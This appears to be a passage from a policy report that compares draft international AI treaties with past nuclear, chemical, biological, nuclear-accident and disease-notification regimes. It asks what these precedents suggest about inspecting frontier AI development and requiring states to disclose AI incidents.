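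Two leaders at the summit suggested a way to gain power over developers without a new treaty. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a model in an emergency, and wanted this to be "a condition of the sale". Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to enter markets. Like the AI Act, both ideas rely on a state's control of its own market, so they would not need the consent of the developer's home government. But Barbados has far less bargaining power than the EU, and a developer might decline to sell there.

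The United Kingdom wants to use its G20 presidency to form a coalition of willing states to regulate AI, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). In early December, King Charles III presented the Dumfries House Principles, under which AI developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles' industry backers did not design them to shape future regulation.

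### The draft treaties

The three drafts all start from the possibility of human extinction, but they differ on what anyone would have to show before using a power. Miotti and Wasil would ban the development of AI systems above an agreed cap on computing. Their treaty would also commit states to test emergency plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the cap. The cap is a proxy for danger, so nobody would have to show that a particular model was dangerous, and a state could contest only the amount of computing. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires a finding of unacceptable risk before a pause, and a state could contest that finding.

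Scher and colleagues make the most complete argument, in three steps. The preamble concerns superintelligence, which does not yet exist. Article I extends the ban to activities that "materially advance" towards superintelligence, because it is uncertain when further progress would produce it. Article II then presumes that any unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence, and mentions no way to rebut that presumption. A company that trained a medical model above the limits without first obtaining an exception would therefore count as pursuing superintelligence, whatever its purpose.

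This structure turns a disputed forecast into a rule that inspectors can apply by counting operations, but the rule also covers a great deal of work that nobody has shown to be dangerous. The general ceiling is 10²⁴ operations, and a separate limit of 10²³ applies to further training of existing models. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the *Summary*, a guide to the draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The largest cluster that could escape monitoring, 16 H100 processors, is about what a well-funded university laboratory has. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses and defend low ones by arguing that a threshold set too high could be disastrous.

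The draft cites a precedent for each of its main verification duties:

| Articles | What parties would accept | Main precedents cited |
|---|---|---|
| V | Moving large chip clusters into monitored facilities | START I, the 1991 American-Soviet nuclear arms treaty |
| VI | Monitoring of chip factories and sales | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitoring; the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
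| VII | Checks on what the chips are doing | Sharing of missile-test data under START I; IAEA cameras and sensors |
| VIII and IX | Limits on research, with national agencies to enforce them | The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and other American rules |
| X | Challenge inspections, whistleblower channels and national intelligence gathering | The Chemical Weapons Convention; nuclear arms agreements |
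| XIII | Secure tests of new models, with details secret by default | IAEA reports on developments in nuclear science |

Scher and colleagues treat these precedents as evidence that states can adopt such measures, not that the measures will work for AI. Even by that standard, the precedents support inspections better than limits on research. States have accepted foreign inspectors at missile and chemical sites, but the main precedents for restricting research are laws the United States imposed on its own scientists. Those laws do not show that a state would let an international body decide which algorithms its researchers may study.

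Timing is another weakness. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons limited the spread of a weapon that already existed, whereas their draft would prevent a technology from being created. Their precedent for acting in advance is a protocol that bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons. As they note, the protocol does not try to stop anyone from testing such a weapon or making one by accident, and their draft would have to do both.

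### Extinction or serious risk in the preamble

A preamble about extinction can justify stronger powers than one about serious but unspecified risk. If a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, a ban, permanent monitoring of chips and limits on research all plausibly serve the treaty's purpose. The "serious risks" in the Finnish-Norwegian call would more naturally justify testing, incident reports and meetings. But "serious risks" covers more subjects, and with that wording state B would avoid the dispute over whether help with a pathogen falls within the treaty's purpose.

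The two kinds of preamble also differ in what governments are asked to believe. The signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call rely mainly on incidents that have already happened. A government that signed the draft by Scher and colleagues would declare itself alarmed by the prospect that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people". Scher and colleagues do not need such a strong claim, because they contend that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable. A preamble stating that superintelligence "could" kill everyone would support nearly the same powers, and governments that consider extinction possible but unlikely could sign it honestly.

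Within two months, 32 states had joined the Finnish-Norwegian call, while none has adopted any of the three drafts. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of wording, because the call requires almost nothing of its signatories and the drafts would require a great deal. An earlier text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), suggests that grave language is not the main obstacle. In it, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. But the operative language was very weak, as the signatories merely "encourage" developers to be transparent and accountable about how they monitor and reduce potentially harmful capabilities.

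The nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which has 191 parties, is also justified by catastrophic risk. Its preamble cites the devastation that nuclear war would bring to "all mankind". But those governments already had evidence of the danger, since nuclear weapons had destroyed two cities. The preamble also promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues copied this promise by including access to safe AI, though their draft would offer much less of the technology than developers now sell.

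More states could probably sign a preamble that cited serious risk and named extinction as its most extreme form, provided the first powers were mild. MIRI itself expects states to start small. It suggests that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and give advance notice of major training runs, and only later agree to verifiable limits on training. A government could accept the early steps because it feared an accident or a cyberattack, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

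### Opposition to international powers

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the head of the US delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. He argued that bureaucracy and centralised control would keep people from the technology's benefits. The Trump administration has preferred voluntary measures, and in September several technology companies accepted a voluntary code of conduct on AI safety, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. The same report listed Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as supporters of continued rapid development.

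Scher and colleagues support strong powers but concede that their proposed agreement would forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and risk leaking sensitive information through verification. They also accept that it would create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, although they consider this danger smaller than on the current path. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely could reasonably decide that the agreement is not worth these drawbacks.

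A more alarming preamble would not necessarily change the American position, because the United States objects largely to who would hold the power. A government can believe that AI is dangerous and still insist on dealing with the danger itself. Scher and colleagues try to accommodate this by proposing a governing council that would give the United States a veto, but the United States and China would control inspections of every other party. Balakrishnan told the General Assembly that a durable arrangement must give all states a meaningful stake, including those without advanced models. Mottley complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them.

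## Why states accepted inspection of nuclear, chemical and biological activities

The draft AI treaties borrow most of their inspection powers from nuclear and chemical arms control. Governments justified their treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in much the same way, by the number of people such weapons could kill. Yet international inspectors visit nuclear and chemical plants but have no right to visit biological laboratories, so the size of the danger alone cannot explain why states accept inspection.

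### The nuclear bargain

The preamble of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which opened for signature in 1968, begins with the devastation of nuclear war and states that the spread of nuclear weapons would make such a war more likely. Five states had already tested nuclear weapons by 1964, and President Kennedy had warned that as many as 25 might have them in the 1970s.

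Article III of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and related checks, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that they do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Safeguards inspectors therefore have no mandate over reactor safety, although a reactor accident can also be a disaster.

States without nuclear weapons received two promises in return. Article IV of the NPT recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Article III also created commercial pressure by forbidding parties to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards.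 A country that wanted to buy a reactor therefore had a reason to accept inspectors, whatever it thought about the risk of war.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was unequal because it let the five recognised nuclear powers keep their weapons and did not require them to accept inspection. West Germany and Japan worried that inspectors would reveal their civil nuclear industries' secrets, while competitors in the nuclear powers would not be inspected. To reassure them, the United States and the United Kingdom offered in December 1967 to open their own civil plants to inspection.

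The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections under a separate agreement with each state. The model for these agreements, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), is better known by its document number, INFCIRC/153. It sets up a form of bookkeeping:

1. The state sends the agency an initial report on all the nuclear material that the agreement covers.
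2. It reports changes in its stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur.
3. Inspectors compare these reports with each plant's records, measure the material themselves, take samples and use seals or surveillance equipment.
4. For each accounting area, the agency calculates how much material is missing from the books.

The calculation is simple:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

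If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, somebody has made a mistake, lost material or diverted it.

The IAEA model restricts inspectors heavily. On routine visits they have access only to agreed "strategic points" and the accounting records. They usually give 24 hours' notice at plants that handle plutonium or more highly enriched uranium and a week's notice elsewhere, although they can make some visits unannounced. A state may reject individual inspectors and keep its most sensitive designs on its own premises, where the agency can examine them. The agency must ask only for the information it needs and protect commercial secrets.

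Inspectors also may not operate a plant or direct its staff. If the agency cannot verify that a state has diverted no nuclear material, its Board of Governors can report this to the UN Security Council and withdraw the agency's assistance, but it cannot shut the plant. States accepted measurement and reporting because of the danger of nuclear war, but they left any coercion to the Security Council. An international body with the power to halt an AI training run would go beyond this precedent.

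Routine inspection is now normal in most of the world. The IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024 and could draw conclusions about 175 of them. The other 15 had older agreements for states with little or no nuclear material.

### Special inspections and North Korea

Checking a state's nuclear records works only if the records are complete, so the IAEA model also allows special inspections, which can go beyond the agreed points. The agency may seek one when the information from a state "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities", without first proving a breach. It must consult the state, and any extra access needs the state's agreement. If the state refuses, the Board can decide that access is "essential and urgent" and call on the state to act without delay, even during a formal dispute over the matter.

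North Korea was the first serious test. It joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement entered into force only in 1992. It declared a small quantity of plutonium, which it claimed to have separated from spent fuel in a single operation in 1990. The IAEA's samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and had not declared all of it, but they could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms. The agency's director general told the Security Council that the declared plutonium and the declared waste were like two gloves that did not match (IAEA, 1993).

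Waste was the best clue to plutonium production because a few kilograms of plutonium take up no more space than a fist, while producing each kilogram leaves about 200 cubic metres of waste. In September 1992, North Korea let International Atomic Energy Agency officials into a building that appeared to have one storey. Satellite pictures from another government later showed that landscaping had hidden a lower storey. Other pictures showed workers covering a likely waste store with earth and planting trees on it.

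The agency formally requested a special inspection of both sites on 9 February 1993. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the agency was relying on a third party's intelligence. The agency replied that military status could not exempt a site when there was reason to think it relevant to safeguards, and offered to discuss how to protect legitimate secrets. On 25 February, the Board declared access essential and urgent.

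On 12 March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Article X allows this on three months' notice if a state decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The IAEA Board found North Korea in breach on 1 April and reported it to the Security Council, which adopted a resolution in May calling on it to comply, according to RFE/RL. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, but the IAEA reported in 1994 that it still had no access to the sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

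The agency detected the discrepancy within months and had a legal right to pursue it, but neither the agency nor the Security Council got inspectors into the two sites. If an AI treaty had a similar withdrawal clause, a state could likewise refuse an inspection, give notice and keep its model.

### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq, which already had a safeguards agreement. They had missed the programme because they had been checking what Iraq declared. Some of the work took place in buildings next to ones under inspection, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a history of the response, attributes the five-year reappraisal that followed to this failure.

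In May 1997, the IAEA's Board approved a model for an additional agreement, which the agency describes as a response to both Iraq and North Korea. A state that accepts this Additional Protocol must declare much more, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of certain equipment. It must also grant "complementary access", which lets inspectors look for undeclared material and activities. Inspectors can enter a location within 24 hours, and sometimes within two, as World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* explains. They used this power 183 times in 2018. More than 140 states have accepted the protocol, but each had to consent separately, because a narrowly avoided catastrophe in one country did not give the agency new rights in any other.

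The protocol has exposed undeclared activity. After visits in 2019 and 2020, the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran. It reported that Iran had tried to clean up the sites and had given no credible explanation. Iran stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

Routine inspection in Iran has now largely broken down as well. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that Iran had still not let inspectors back into those sites by November 2026. Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade. The IAEA normally checks such material every month, but by June 2026 it could not establish the stockpile's size or location, according to *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (Associated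 Press, 2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September.

A government considering an AI treaty could conclude from this that a list of declared sites helps inspectors, but that an enemy could also use it to choose targets.

### Inspection of the chemical industry

Armies used poison gas on a large scale in the First World War, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and its own Kurdish population, killing thousands of people in the town of Halabja in 1988. The end of the Cold War made agreement easier, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993. In its preamble, the parties state that they are determined, "for the sake of all mankind", to exclude completely any possibility of chemical weapons being used.

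Unlike the NPT, the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same ban to everyone. Under the first general obligation, quoted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, no party may develop, produce, acquire, keep or transfer chemical weapons "under any circumstances". In the preamble, the parties also promise to support peaceful chemistry and economic development. Parties must restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, so a country with a large chemical industry had a commercial reason to join. American chemical companies helped work out the inspection rules and supported ratification.

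The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections and monitors every place where a party stores or destroys chemical weapons, with inspectors and instruments on site, as the convention's article on *Chemical weapons* requires. For civilian industry, the convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their danger and ordinary uses. Companies report production above set quantities to their government, which declares the plants to the OPCW, and inspectors visit a selection of them. A plant that makes chemicals on the third list, many of which have large commercial markets, gets 120 hours' notice of an inspection that normally lasts no more than 24 hours.

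The OPCW also sends samples for analysis to outside laboratories, which must pass regular proficiency tests, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025). An AI treaty could do the same for model evaluations, so that a developer would not have to trust a rival government's testers.

In July 2023, the OPCW confirmed that all declared chemical weapons had been destroyed. It could not confirm the same for undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after the country joined.

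### Challenge inspection

The convention's answer to suspected cheating is the challenge inspection, which any party can request at any place in another party's territory. The host has no right to refuse. The procedure in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* and the convention's annex on verification runs as follows:

1. The requesting state sends the OPCW a request with the information behind its suspicion. It may ask the host for clarification first, and the host then has 10 days to answer.
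2. The OPCW's director-general checks that the request is in order and notifies the host at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country.
3. The Executive Council, a group of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention.
4. The inspectors secure the site and negotiate access. The host must let them inside within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and the inspection may last up to 84 hours.
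5. The inspectors' report goes to all parties. The Council considers whether the host broke the convention and whether the requesting state abused its right, in which case that state may have to bear some of the cost.

An inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all Council members, or 31, vote to stop it. Neither the requesting state nor the host may take part in the decision. Under the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, an inspection could begin only if the treaty's council agreed by consensus.

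States accepted such a strong right only after they had found a way to protect their secrets. In 1984, the United States proposed inspections that no party could refuse. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, American officials began to worry about what foreign inspectors might see at American military sites. Britain ran practice inspections at sensitive facilities, and the negotiators settled on managed access, which lets a state protect secrets during an inspection.

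Under managed access, the host can cover equipment, remove sensitive papers, log off computers and limit sample analysis to testing for particular chemicals. It can open only the rooms that inspectors choose at random. Constitutional rules on searches and property may also limit access. But a host that withholds full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way, and the inspectors will assess in their report how far it cooperated.

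The convention's Confidentiality Annex governs how the OPCW handles information. The OPCW may ask only for what it needs, and its staff may see confidential material only if their work requires it. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The director-general must investigate suspected leaks and can discipline staff, and a commission settles disputes between states about breaches. The annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff, so a company that lost a valuable secret might struggle to recover its losses.

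No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) cites research that documented at least 336 chemical attacks during the Syrian civil war, but states relied on special OPCW missions and UN investigations instead. A state that requests a challenge inspection has to reveal some of its intelligence, risks a retaliatory request and may get a report that clears the suspect. The procedure may deter cheating even if nobody uses it, but nobody knows how well it would work against a host determined to obstruct it.

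The timetable is a more obvious problem for AI. A host can take up to 108 hours to let inspectors in, though they can watch the exits and take samples around the perimeter while they wait. Chemical residues may survive a clean-up, but a developer could copy a model elsewhere over a network and erase it from the site in much less time than that. The draft by Scher and colleagues shortens the wait to 24 hours, which might still be too long.

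### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its justification is as grave as the chemical treaty's and is worded almost identically. The parties are determined, "for the sake of all mankind", to exclude completely the possibility of biological agents being used as weapons. They promise never to develop, produce or keep such weapons. But the convention has no inspectors, no routine declarations like those required of chemical plants, and no international organisation to check compliance.

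In 1972, governments could accept a biological weapons ban without inspection because they did not expect to lose much. The United States had renounced the weapons in 1969, many officers doubted their military value, and diplomats thought inspection impractical. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not acknowledge the programme until 1992.

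These revelations and the discovery of Iraq's biological programme led the parties to negotiate a verification protocol from 1995. By 2001, the chairman had produced a complete draft. It would have required states to declare their biological defence programmes, high-security laboratories and some vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited a selection of these sites and investigated suspected breaches.

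The United States rejected the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not make compliance easier to verify and would endanger national security and confidential business information. Pharmaceutical companies had opposed routine visits for similar reasons. In December, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the review conference broke up without agreement.

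The objection about detection rests on dual use, meaning that the same knowledge and equipment can serve peaceful or hostile purposes. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. A small sample can multiply into a large quantity within days, so a state that cheats doesn't need to keep a stockpile. Many dangerous microbes also occur in nature. An inspector who found anthrax in a laboratory would still have to establish why it was there.

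The objection about trade secrets was also stronger in biotechnology than in the chemical industry. Inspectors at a chemical plant can often test for a listed substance without learning how the company makes its products. In biotechnology, the organism itself may be the secret, and a sample could let a competitor grow more. AI seems closer to biotechnology in this respect, because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run or copy the model.

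Supporters of the protocol, including European allies of the United States, hoped that declarations and visits would make cheating harder and riskier, though they did not expect the protocol to catch every violation. They could also point out that the United States had accepted managed access for chemical weapons. The United States nonetheless objected that inspection would miss determined cheats and expose honest companies' secrets. An AI treaty would probably face both objections together.

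Under Article VI of the convention, a party that finds another in breach may complain to the Security Council and must include all possible evidence. The parties must cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. But a permanent member can veto an investigation, and the complaining state has no right of access to collect its evidence. Russia complained under Article VI in 2022, accusing the United States of supporting military biological work in Ukraine. Its draft resolution for an investigation received two votes in favour and three against, with ten abstentions, so it would have failed even without a veto.

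The parties to the Biological Weapons Convention set up a new working group in 2022 on subjects including compliance and verification. In September 2025, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system. Neither initiative has yet given inspectors the right to enter laboratories.

### How AI compares

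The success of nuclear and chemical inspection seems to have depended on four conditions besides the gravity of the danger.

| Condition | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated weapon | Destroyed two cities in 1945 | Mass casualties in several wars | Secret programmes, but little large-scale use | Serious incidents, but no catastrophe |
| Detectable material | Uranium and plutonium | Listed chemicals, often in large quantities | Organisms that multiply from a small sample | Chips and data centres, but not copies of models |
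| Shared ban | Only on states without the weapons | On all parties | On all parties | None in force |
| Benefit in return | Nuclear technology | Chemical trade and help against attack | General promise of scientific exchange | Proposed access to chips or safe AI |
| International inspection | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The comparison is limited because three treaties are too few to separate the effects of these conditions. The biological convention also came earlier than the chemical one, when the Soviet Union was more hostile to inspectors, and its proposed inspection protocol failed largely because of one powerful government. Still, the biological case shows that the gravity of the threat was not enough on its own to make states accept inspection. The parties agreed that the weapons were abhorrent and banned them completely, but they could not agree that inspection would reveal much.

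Negotiators of the nuclear and chemical treaties could disagree about remedies while agreeing that the weapons worked. With AI, there has been no demonstrated catastrophe to settle whether it can cause one.

The missing ban is a more practical difficulty. A power of disclosure can operate without a ban, but inspectors looking for violations need a rule to check against. Suppose state B in the hypothetical case could request an inspection to resolve a question about "possible non-compliance", as a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can. The leaked report shows only that A's model might help someone make a pathogen. Unless the treaty prohibited such a model or required safeguards on it, A could accept everything in the report and still be in compliance.

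AI treaties could offer states a benefit in return for accepting inspection, and the restrictions on chip sales in the draft by Scher and colleagues resemble the NPT's rules on nuclear supply. The offer would be most valuable to states that could not otherwise obtain the technology. A government that can download a capable model for free has less reason to accept inspectors in return for access to a safe one. The United States and China would need some other reward because they already have chips and models.

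### Chips as the detectable material

Scher and colleagues propose monitoring chips because they think chips can serve the same purpose in AI inspections as uranium does in nuclear inspections. Training a frontier model takes large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, and data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors could therefore track chips from the factory onwards and investigate any that disappeared.

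The nuclear formula suggests why this could work. It subtracts removals and closing stock from earlier stock, which makes sense only for things that cannot copy themselves. Chips and uranium meet that condition, but bacteria and AI models do not. North Korea's waste is another parallel, because a model can fit on a device smaller than a fist, but the data centre that trained it needs buildings, cooling and power lines that are much harder to hide. In this respect, training frontier models looks easier to inspect than biological research.

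The parallel is weaker once inspectors have found the chips. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so its presence in an unexpected place is itself suspicious. The same chips can train a medical model, run a chatbot or develop a dangerous system, and inspectors cannot tell which by counting them. The draft by Scher and colleagues therefore also requires checks on what the chips are doing, which bring inspectors much closer to a developer's secrets. A computing threshold also goes out of date as algorithms improve, whereas the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, a figure based on physics.

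Inspectors would also need a complete starting inventory of chips. Companies have already sold very large numbers of advanced chips, some through resellers and smugglers. A state might declare most of its chips and hide a cluster, as Iraq hid its nuclear programme beside inspected buildings. An additional protocol for AI could give inspectors access to undeclared sites, but inspections would be more intrusive.

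Even a perfect count would miss some risks. Once a developer has trained a model, others can run copies on far fewer chips, perhaps too few to reach any monitoring threshold. In the hypothetical case, inspectors with good records could tell B how much computing A's developer had used, but they would need to examine the model itself and the developer's records to tell B whether the model helps people make pathogens or who already has a copy.

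## Why states accepted notification duties for accidents, disease and environmental harm

Several agreements outside arms control require disclosure about activities that remain lawful. A state breaks no rule by running a reactor or suffering an outbreak, but the harm may cross a border, and neighbours who hear of it early can test food, shelter people or prepare hospitals. Under most of these agreements, a state that gives notice admits no wrongdoing and does not have to let anyone in to inspect. Robinson and Üzümcü (2026), a former Irish president and a former head of the OPCW, cite infectious diseases as well as nuclear weapons as global risks that states have already governed, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*.

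### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. Two days later, radiation set off alarms at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening.

States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It entered into force a month later, on 27 October 1986, and now has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*. The speed is less surprising because the convention needed the consent of only three states to enter into force and imposes no burden on a party until an accident happens.

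Article 1 of the *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) applies the duty to notify to accidents involving a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant or a shipment of radioactive waste. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

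The host state must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any state that the accident may physically affect, giving its nature, time and place. It must promptly provide what it knows about the cause, the size and composition of the release, the weather, its monitoring results and the protective measures it has taken or planned. It must update this information and, as far as is reasonably practicable, answer affected states' questions. It may mark details as confidential. The IAEA passes the notice on to other states, but the convention gives the agency no right to investigate the accident.

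The convention does not define "radiological safety significance", so the state where an accident happens, which has the most reason to hide it, is the first to judge whether it must notify others. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied that there had been an accident at its nuclear plant there. The levels over Europe were too low to endanger health, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not require it to notify anyone.

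Article 1 covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which includes military reactors such as those on submarines. Its list omits nuclear weapons, and under Article 3 parties "may" notify others of accidents outside the list but do not have to. The five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would voluntarily report accidents with their weapons. An AI treaty could similarly require notification for military data centres and leave it voluntary for weapons systems. That would still cover more than the Council of Europe's AI convention, which excludes national defence altogether.

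### Outbreaks of disease

The International Health Regulations bind 197 parties. The World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the current version in 2005, after the 2003 outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS). Unusually, once WHO's assembly adopts the regulations or an amendment, every member is bound unless it objects before a deadline. States consented to this procedure when they joined WHO, so their silence counts as agreement.

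Annex 2 contains a decision instrument, which is a flow chart for officials. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, are always notifiable. For other events, officials ask four questions:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

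Under the International Health Regulations, a state must notify WHO of an event that meets any two of four criteria. It must therefore report a serious and unusual event even if officials see no significant risk that it will spread abroad.

Article 6, which the Council of the EU reproduces, requires notice "within 24 hours of assessment of public health information". The deadline runs from the assessment, and a separate annex expects national authorities to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours. A state could therefore notify WHO three days after the first report reached its authorities and still comply. After notifying WHO, the state must keep sending it details such as laboratory results, case and death counts, and the control measures in use.

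Under Articles 9 and 10, WHO may consider reports from sources other than state notices, including the press and doctors, and must ask the state concerned to verify any that suggest an international emergency. The state has 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has. WHO must also offer to help assess the danger. If the state refuses the offer and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other states. Before 2024, the wording was "may". Other states must also tell WHO within 24 hours, as far as practicable, if they find imported or exported cases that could spread disease.

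In the hypothetical AI case, this procedure would help state B more than anything in the nuclear convention would. B could give the leaked test report to an international secretariat, which would ask state A about it and could expect an answer the next day. B would not have to prove that the report was genuine or accuse A of breaking a rule.

WHO's director-general decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated response. The director-general consults the affected state, but if they still disagree after 48 hours, the director-general can decide without the state's consent after hearing a committee of experts. The declaration leads only to non-binding recommendations. Even when a disease might kill millions, WHO cannot order a state to close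 a laboratory or let investigators into one.

### The 2024 amendments and the Pandemic Agreement

In June 2024, WHO's members created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and that threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The members also set up a committee to help states carry out the regulations, though it cannot enforce them. Most of the other changes concern fairer access to medical products and funding. *The New IHR Amendments 2024* (Centre for International Law, 2024) predicts that any improvement in countries' capacities will be gradual.

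The amendments took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025. Eleven states had rejected them: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven rejected them because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and they intended to withdraw their rejections later. Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to have objected mainly to interference with their sovereignty. The United States had reversed its position, since American proposals in January 2022 had started the negotiations. An AI treaty that used the same opt-out procedure could update its rules quickly, but different versions might then bind different states.

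WHO's members adopted a separate Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no state can sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from studying them. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, richer countries want samples and genetic data quickly and resist compulsory contracts for the companies that use them, while developing countries fear giving up the data without any enforceable right to the resulting vaccines. The assembly of May 2026 ended without a deal. That autumn, members were still negotiating even the definition of a "pathogen with pandemic potential" (Ramakrishnan, 2026, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*). In November, they reaffirmed that they would finish the annex for the assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement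 PABS Annex by May* (2026).

After COVID-19 killed millions of people, no government doubted that another pandemic was possible, but states still dispute what they should get in return for disclosing something valuable. AI developers' test results and safety methods are also valuable, so a shared belief in the danger of AI would probably not settle the terms for sharing them.

### Late notification of COVID-19

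On 31 December 2019, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China, from public sources, including a statement by the city's health commission. It asked China for information the next day. China replied on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require a reply within 24 hours. WHO declared an emergency on 30 January.

In May 2021, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its members' request, found that the procedures for notification and for declaring an emergency were too slow. It thought that WHO could have declared the emergency a week earlier. It also found that many governments did little in February, after the declaration, so earlier notice would have saved lives only if governments had acted on it. The panel wanted WHO to be able to publish information without a government's approval and to investigate sites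 at short notice, but states included neither power in the 2024 amendments.

A second review, of the regulations themselves, found that fear of travel and trade restrictions discourages states from reporting promptly. The decision instrument makes this problem worse in one respect, because a significant risk of such restrictions is one of the four grounds for notification, so states have a duty to report in the cases where reporting will harm them most. The regulations tell governments to avoid unnecessary interference with trade, but leave them considerable freedom to impose their own measures. When South African scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, other countries banned flights from southern Africa within days, and the South African government complained that they were punishing it for good science.

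An AI developer would have similar fears about liability and damage to its reputation, and a notification duty that ignores them will probably produce late and vague notices.

### Ozone

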